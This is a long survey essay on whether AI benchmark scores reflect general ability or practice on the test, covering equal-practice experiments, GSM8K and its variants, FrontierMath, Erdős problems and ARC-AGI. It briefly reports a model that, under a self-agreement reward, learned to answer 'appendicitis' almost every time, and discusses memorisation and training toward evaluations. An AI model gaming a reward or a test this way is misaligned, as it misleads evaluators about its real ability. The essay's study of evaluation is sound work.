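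The researchers fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

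The average tau rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 afterwards. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average before practice and 88% afterwards. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which one would expect to give similar rankings anyway, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Equal practice also strengthened the link between loss and scores, which is the weaker step in forecasting from compute. Zhang and colleagues measured loss by testing how well the models predicted text published in 2025, after all the models had been released. Before practice, the loss ranking agreed only modestly with the benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.48. The average rose to 0.74 once the models had practised on the material in question. For base models, the loss ranking before practice also agreed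 well with the benchmark rankings after practice, at 0.78. Loss predicts only the order of the models here, so a forecaster could not use this result to estimate their scores.

The team then looked for common factors behind the scores and found that a single factor accounted for 70% of the variation before practice and 86% afterwards. Models trained with more compute scored higher on this factor, although the main paper shows this in a graph without a correlation coefficient, and only for models whose makers disclosed how much training text they had used. Much of the apparent difference in models' strengths, such as one being better at science and another at language, was probably a difference in preparation.

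The 200-fold range in model size probably accounts for part of the high agreement, as with the models that Desai and colleagues compared. The range cannot explain why agreement rose, since the models were the same before and after practice, but it would make 0.76 a poor guide to how well benchmarks agree about models of similar ability. The team also left out six benchmarks with anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining 24 were multiple-choice tests, so the common factor may be partly an ability to learn that kind of test.

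### Models trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is a form of practice, and many research groups have reported large gains from it on mathematics benchmarks.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the equal-practice idea to such models. They first had to find a suitable form of practice. When they fine-tuned one small model on four sets of worked solutions, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which set it was trained on. This is also a problem for the earlier experiments, because "the same practice" could favour different models depending on the material researchers choose.

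In their alternative, the model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and training rewards those that match the most common one.

One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained for mathematics, with versions that other groups had trained further. In the published results, the further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points. After every model had the same practice, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of those versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on solutions written by a much stronger model, kept its lead.

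The models practised on the test questions without seeing the answers. When Wang and Heckel let small models practise on half the questions and tested them on the other half, the models scored nearly the same on both halves, which suggests that seeing the questions beforehand gave them little advantage. The scores from before practice are a bigger problem, because they come from other papers. In one comparison, a small Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% after practice, while its trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Practice should not make a model worse, so part of the change may come from differences in how the groups ran the test.

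Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. The base model could probably already solve most of these problems at least some of the time, and learned through practice to do so more consistently. The practice is itself reinforcement learning, so one could object that the base model matched the others only because the practice taught it to reason. But one known answer and a reward for agreeing with itself give a model very little new information.

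Lack of practice can also hide an ability. Wang and Heckel gave several models hospital cases to diagnose, and the smallest, Gemma-3-1B, scored 21.9%, worse than guessing. After practice it scored 42.3%, and two somewhat larger models did about as well as doctors. However, the models received all the findings at once and did not have to decide which examinations to order. The method can also fail badly. When the researchers skipped the first stage, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, so its answers almost always matched one another.

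### Sutskever's two students

By late 2025, people who had helped build AI models were worried about the gap between the models' test scores and their usefulness. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, released that November, Sutskever said that models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

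Sutskever's main explanation starts with how developers choose training material. In the first stage of training, they use nearly all the text they can get, so they don't have to choose much. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to build, and he thinks they take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the evaluations they want the model to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, they would score well but disappoint in use.

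Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

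The comparison makes a persuasive point about what an employer can infer from a contest result. Doing well after 100 hours of practice is evidence of an ability to learn, while doing well after 10,000 may mainly reflect the amount of practice. But the comparison does not show that drilling harmed the student who did 10,000 hours, or that he learned nothing useful from it. Sutskever's argument also requires that models carry less over from practice than people do. He thinks this is true, and points out that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data but does not make the same mistakes. He makes clear that his account of what companies do in reinforcement learning is partly hearsay.

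*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) shows how much narrow practice can help. It used reinforcement learning to train models with only 107 million parameters on several families of logic problems. On those families, the models were competitive with general models such as GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, which were given three examples in the prompt. This result does not suggest that the small models could replace GPT-5.4 for office work.

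### The reply that practice is learning

One reply to Sutskever is that everyone learns by practising. Surgeons practise operations and translators practise translating, and nobody calls their skill fake because of it. If contest problems do not teach a model good judgement about software, developers can add tasks that require it. Once the practice covers everything the job involves, a model that does well in practice can do the job. Patel made part of this argument to Sutskever when he suggested widening the range of training tasks. He also suggested that the first stage of training might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice, because the training text contains so much relevant material.

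Some evidence suggests that practice can carry over to other subjects. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained two small base models on identical data, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation of worked examples. The models trained by reinforcement learning did well across a range of subjects, while those trained by imitation sometimes lost abilities. However, this evidence also consists of benchmark scores. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) warns that high scores after reinforcement learning can conceal brittle behaviour, and recommends tests that change the conditions or facts of a problem.

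The reply is most convincing for jobs whose tasks repeat. A model that has practised every common kind of insurance claim may handle nearly all the claims it receives. The reply is less convincing for jobs where new kinds of problem keep arising, because the useful skill there is learning from little practice. The two sides could agree about a particular product if its maker had trained the model on so much of the work that poor generalisation seldom mattered.

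The equal-practice tests researchers have run so far cannot settle the dispute. They give every model plenty of practice on the kind of task being tested, which is like giving both students 10,000 hours of practice. The students might then score the same, which would hide the difference Sutskever cares about.

A better experiment would withhold whole families of tasks. Suppose developers train two copies of a model with the same compute. One practises many families, including medical diagnosis, and the other practises the same families except diagnosis. Both then take a diagnosis test. The shortfall is the first copy's score minus the second's:

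shortfall = score with practice on the family − score without it

Researchers would repeat this for other withheld families while raising the number of families used for practice from ten to a hundred and then a thousand. The shortfall should shrink towards zero if wide practice produces general skill. If Sutskever is right about how models generalise, it should stay large, or shrink so slowly that developers could never build enough tasks to close it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a simpler version, testing models on task families other than the one that supplied the rewards.

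Experimenters could also measure how many examples the unpractised copy needs to catch up. A model like the student with 100 hours would need few, and fewer still as its experience widened. People could take the same lessons for comparison. The experimenters would need to choose the withheld families before training and make sure they were not near copies of the practised ones. They would also need some results from real work, since a model could learn to do well on every kind of test and still bring back the first bug.

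Both sides would have to say beforehand which results would count against them. Otherwise, defenders of practice can explain any failure by saying the practice was not wide enough, and Sutskever's supporters can explain any success by saying the training data must have included something similar.

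## Mathematics tests, from school problems to unsolved ones

In mathematics, researchers can check what practice has taught a model by writing new problems like the old ones, altering the old ones, or setting problems that nobody has solved. These checks take fewer resources than withholding whole families of tasks from training would.

The usual starting point is GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark on which older models caught up with newer ones after equal practice. OpenAI published it in 2021, with 7,473 word problems for training and 1,319 for testing, all solvable with the four basic operations of arithmetic. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95%, but the test questions and answers had been online for years, so models could have memorised them.

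### A newly written twin of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for memorisation by having people write a new test, GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This step and an audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with big numbers.

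The comparison is only fair if the two tests are equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also each scored about the same on both tests.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test at almost every size, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. For a model that gets 80% on tests of this length, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so 8 points is a real drop, but a gap of two or three points in a single model is weak evidence of one.

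Even the models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which is more than 25 times its size. If Phi-2's GSM8K score had come only from memorised answers, it would have solved almost none of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions, as a sign of whether it had seen them. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no gap even though their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Memorizing the test questions is therefore only part of the explanation.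 The team suggests that some developers trained their models on similar problems, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

The team favours the explanation that the leading models showed no gap because they were strong enough to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Their makers may instead have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. If the team is right, the missing gap doesn't show that the data was clean, because a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points from memorising answers.

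### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

GSM1k has one score per model, and its problems differ from GSM8K's in every respect at once. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, instead changed one thing at a time. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled each template in 50 ways, and tested 25 models. They also added or removed steps, and in a version called GSM-NoOp they inserted details that have no bearing on the answer. An invented problem shows the kinds of change:

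| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maya packs 6 boxes with 8 candles each, then gives 10 candles to a neighbour. How many does she have left? | 38 |
| Name and numbers | Tomas packs 7 boxes with 9 candles each, then gives 15 candles to a neighbour. How many does he have left? | 48 |
| An extra step | Maya does the same as before, then buys half as many candles as she has left. How many does she have now? | 57 |
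| An irrelevant detail | Maya does the same as at first. Four of the candles she keeps are shorter than the rest. How many does she have left? | 38 |

A model that has learned to subtract the last number would answer 34 to the final version. Many models made this mistake on a similar problem, subtracting five kiwis that were only smaller than average.

Changing the names in a problem affected scores less than changing the numbers. Each added clause lowered accuracy, and the losses grew as the problems got longer. Adding irrelevant details lowered scores the most, including the 65-point loss for Phi-3-mini that Fodor cites. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt did not prevent the drop in the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues show as typical, although some otherwise weaker models improved a great deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating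 steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

The losses may have grown partly because the added clauses were not equally hard. In one example, the first clause introduces a cheaper rate for the later minutes of a phone call. The second adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the solver has to work out the bill, compare it with the limit and calculate a percentage. The growing losses look damaging because independent slips on equally hard steps would make the losses shrink. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, every further step lowers its score by slightly fewer points than the one before.

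### Statistical objections to GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues divided their variants into 50 sets of 100 questions and were surprised by how much a model's score differed between sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. They took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since a new name would not confuse a schoolchild who understood the problems.

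Scores on 100 questions vary a lot by chance, however. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. Its score on a set then has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. Real questions are not all equally hard, which narrows the range somewhat, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is no surprise. It tells us that the model makes mistakes on some versions of a problem, which its average score already implied. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov use this study as their worked example in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), which urges researchers to report confidence intervals and significance tests before drawing conclusions about reasoning. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that the usual formula makes error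 bars too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

The fall from the original questions to the variants is harder to dismiss. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was in the upper half of the model's scores on the variants. If each model were equally likely to land in either half, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 times. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those had slightly easier numbers than the variants, nearly every model would have scored higher on them. The result is consistent with the mild memorisation that GSM1k found, but is only weak independent evidence for it. The fall was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

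None of this arithmetic explains a loss of 65 points. In 2024, irrelevant details really did mislead many models.

Models from 2026 have mostly overcome the problem. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the leading ones now score close to the maximum on 1,000 of the variants. Because ten versions of one problem are not ten independent tests, the post resamples the 100 templates instead of the 1,000 questions. The remaining mistakes on GSM-NoOp mostly come from ambiguous wording. For example, if four of Maya's candles were broken, 38 and 34 are both reasonable answers. Ambiguity probably caused some of the 2024 failures too, but it hardly explains the mistakes on the kiwi problem.

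The post claims only that these models are reliable at elementary arithmetic, not that its result proves true reasoning. Even that claim needs a caveat, because Apple's researchers published the GSM-Symbolic templates in 2024 and later models may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues had also promised to release GSM1k by June 2025. By 2026 neither test was fresh, and developers had moved on to harder ones. Willison quotes a remark on his weblog that AI companies were still reporting GSM8K scores in 2024, and that models then mastered MATH, AIME and the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in quick succession.

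### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred problems that mathematicians wrote for it and that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. A model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens. It has to submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, but it doesn't have to prove that the answer is correct.

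*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025, soon after Epoch released Tier 4, that the best score was 6.3%, or three of 48 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts the best score at launch at about 5%. It also reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem no AI system had solved before, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

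Epoch corrected the benchmark between those two results. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and by June the full review had found errors in 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so a score of 97.6% on the private problems is 40 out of 41 correct.

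A perfect mathematician would have scored below 100% on the old version, and only 62% if the right answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong. The true maximum was probably higher than 62%, since an error in a question doesn't always change its answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, says the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. Testing models on new ImageNet photographs had also preserved their ranking, but lowered their scores.

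The July 2025 and September 2026 figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but Epoch's June corrections cannot account for most of the rise. Epoch had corrected at most 12 of the 40 problems that Astra solved, so at least 28 were unchanged. The best model in July 2025 had solved three problems in total.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Later in 2025, over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems held back (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to show a real difference.

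The argument is stronger for Astra. Even if all seven dropped problems came from the held-back group, 13 held-back problems remained, and a model that missed only one problem must have solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that Epoch held back the same problems after the correction. OpenAI would also have received the text of the questions, but not the solutions, whenever Epoch tested an OpenAI model on the company's servers.

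So leaked answers do not explain the score, but practice on similar problems might explain much of it. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knew and that a program can check, and a developer could commission or generate more problems like them to train on.

### Sixty-eight problems without an answer key

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not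 know of a solution.

Bloom later helped Epoch AI build a more careful test, introduced on 1 September in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). He chose 68 problems that seemed especially hard and interesting from the 652 still listed as unsolved. For each one, a human solution had to be worth a paper in a leading journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

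The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program checks that the proof proves exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 worth of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet connection, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

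Epoch ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes against none would normally be weak evidence of a difference, but Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
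|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run, every time it tried, so luck does not explain those successes. It failed in all 172 attempts at the other problems, most of which it tried two to five times. Some of these failures may be due to Lean, since a model could find a proof but run out of money before formalising it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

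These attempts also provide a little evidence about inference compute. The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. The extra money paid for both larger budgets and repeated tries, and Epoch AI says it has not yet measured the two effects separately.

The same model scored almost 100% on one set of research-level problems and 3% on another. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 evidently did not predict well how often a model could settle an important open question. They may have been better at predicting which model could settle one at all, since the model that completed Tier 4 was also the only one of the five to solve any Erdős problem.

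*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 open problems on the list by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Because OpenAI chose both the problems and the results to publish, the ratio of about nine families per hundred problems isn't a success rate like Epoch's.

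Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. OpenAI turned to open problems after its models reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks.

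The checking is far from complete. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

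When a result has no Lean version, someone has to check it by reading the manuscript, which can be difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection but thought the paper so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. The Hodge proof was still unchecked at the end of November. *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026), a 72news.ru article relaying the Financial Times, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who has found the result useful in his work but doubts whether anyone understands the proof.

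Some later results have had more outside scrutiny. In November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to find a rigorous foundation for the equations of particle physics. They checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran the 17 million lines of code through several independent checkers and certified them within a day or so. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports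 that in December no person yet fully understood the argument, and that the institute offering a $1 million prize for the problem had not decided whether to award it.

A Lean check shows that the code proves the statement written in it. People still have to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the intended problem and, for lesser-known problems, that the result is new and worth having.

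### What is left of the strong hoop-jumping claim

The strong claim that nearly all of a mathematics score is specific to the test now looks false. Phi-2 had one of the larger gaps between GSM8K and its twin, but it still kept most of its score on the twin's new problems. Later models settled questions that had no answer key, which a system that could only pass mathematics tests could not have done. Astra's five Erdős solutions passed a checker that Epoch ran, so that evidence would stand even if a good share of OpenAI's unchecked manuscripts turned out to be wrong.

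The weak claim is well supported. Some models lost several points on the new school problems, and a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 coincided with a score of 3% on Bloom's list.

Nobody could leak the solution to an open problem, but a sceptic can still argue that most of the ideas needed for it may already be in print. Experts told Scientific American that two of the best results in an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, used recent ideas from other people's papers without proper citation. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI also drew on their unpublished work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, but OpenAI denies this.

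The later breakthroughs also built on human groundwork. The Yang–Mills proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that the other half of the problem is "pretty far off", because no comparable groundwork exists for it. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a related statement and, by his own account, steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude overtook him.

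The results are still real, since human mathematicians also build on earlier papers. But this reliance on earlier work suggests that models are better at completing a line of work than at starting one. Witten's guess gives a way to test that idea. If a model solved the other half of Yang–Mills without new human groundwork, that would be strong evidence against it.

It is much less clear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check a numerical answer and Lean can check a whole proof, so a developer can have a model practise on an enormous number of problems without paying anyone to mark them. Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice might well prove new theorems in the subject he had practised and still do other work poorly. Few jobs have anything like Lean; no program can check whether a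 manager hired the right person, for example, and the evidence may take years to arrive.

Mathematics involves more than proving statements. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times that the subject has always been about building structures and understanding them. Bloom picked the 68 problems, and people have to work out what many of the new proofs mean. A model that learned to choose good problems and write proofs that mathematicians could use would be showing skills that can't be marked automatically, and that models therefore get much less practice at.

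## ARC-AGI: puzzles meant to defeat practice

A model can practise mathematics almost without limit because a program can mark its answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a test of 1,000 small visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, on which he hoped practice would not help. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can. Two harder versions of the test followed as models got better at the puzzles.

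### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought his field misread its successes at games. In the 1970s many people believed that chess called on the whole range of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but little of what its makers learned carried over to anything except similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a machine can reach the same level without that ability.

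A developer can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by building knowledge of the task into a program or training it on more data. He imagines a program that stores an action for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the action from the most similar old one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unfamiliar. He also cites a real program, OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play and beat top players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

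Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill across a range of tasks from the same starting knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks that differ more from that experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge, and one needs ten hours of practice to do an unfamiliar task well while the other needs a thousand. They would get the same score on a test of their final skill, but under this definition the first is far more intelligent. Sutskever's two programming students differ in the same way.

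*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet himself doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. A more practical problem is that nobody can say how much relevant knowledge a large language model starts with. Chollet admitted that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, which rules out comparing a person with a model trained on much of the web.

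### The bouncing line

In one of Chollet's puzzles, the solver sees pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The first grid of each pair contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second, the line continues to the obstacle and bounces off it. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, square by square, without being told the rule. Puzzles have 3.3 example pairs on average. Only an exactly correct grid counts, though the original rules allowed three tries.

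Several design features make practice less useful. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help, and three or four examples are too few for ordinary training. Most puzzles are handmade, because developers could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them. The puzzles contain no words and rely only on ideas that some psychologists think people are born with, for example that objects hold together, small collections can be counted, and one shape can be inside another. Chollet also kept 200 puzzles private.

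Chollet's evidence about human performance was thin. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. He also acknowledged that nobody had shown that scores predicted anything outside the test, and that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He expected that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative.

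### What o3's score cost

For five years, language models solved few of the puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although the compute used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year. Someone extrapolating from these scores in early 2024 would have expected the next model to do poorly too. Programs written for the contest did better. The 2020 winner scored about 20% by trying combinations of handwritten operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in the puzzle it is solving.

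In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored far higher than any earlier language model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 puzzles that the organisers had kept off the internet. OpenAI had o3 produce either 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle:

| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
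| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and cut the failures roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If the power law from the first section applied here, its exponent would be about 0.13, but two points are not enough to show that it does. Human solvers cost ARC Prize about $5 a puzzle. At the second setting, o3 cost about 900 times as much, so its score of 87.5% did not mean it was ready to replace them.

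Dollar figures like these depend on a price that ARC Prize had to assume, because the model was not yet on sale. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for a separate six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run, which seems to date from when it used the price of another model, o1-pro. At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize has since adopted, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880. The token count is safer to compare because it never changed.

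Chollet treated compute as a secondary cause of these scores. He argued that running GPT-4 with more compute could not have produced them, because GPT-4 could only retrieve patterns it had learned, whereas o3 seemed to search for a new combination of those patterns to fit each puzzle. He was guessing about how o3 worked. But o3 had already reached 75.7% with six attempts, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o did not depend on the enormous compute budget.

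Practice is harder to rule out, because OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet's rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had no untrained copy of o3 to test, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped. ARC Prize also reported that a large collection of contest programs that used little compute could, when combined, score 81% on the private puzzles. Evidently, a system much narrower than general intelligence could score high on ARC-AGI-1.

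### ARC-AGI-2 and the return of practice

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had by then founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format was the same, but the rules had more steps and depended more on context. This time the organisers tested the puzzles on over 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve every one. A puzzle took them about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

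Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with a great deal of compute. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives estimates at launch of 4% for o3 on a low setting and 1% for o1-pro. It also mentions a common criticism of the o3 result, that the benchmark had set no limit on compute. By December 2025, ARC Prize was giving the cost next to each score:

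| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the 2025 contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |

Each step up the table costs 11 to 14 times as much and gains 14 to 16 points. The table compares three different systems, and the contest used a separate private set of puzzles, so these figures don't establish a general price for higher scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, describes competitive networks with only 7 million parameters and no general training. Most of the best systems in 2025 repeatedly revised a candidate solution in response to feedback, which uses more compute but helps only if the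 revisions are good.

NVARC's entry also shows how developers got around Chollet's defences. It was a small model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on artificial puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the big AI companies did something similar on a much larger scale, whether or not they intended to. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how easily a developer could do this. The developer has a model invent puzzles and solve them, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats this until the model has trained on millions of puzzles. Each test puzzle would still be new, but it would closely resemble puzzles in the training data.

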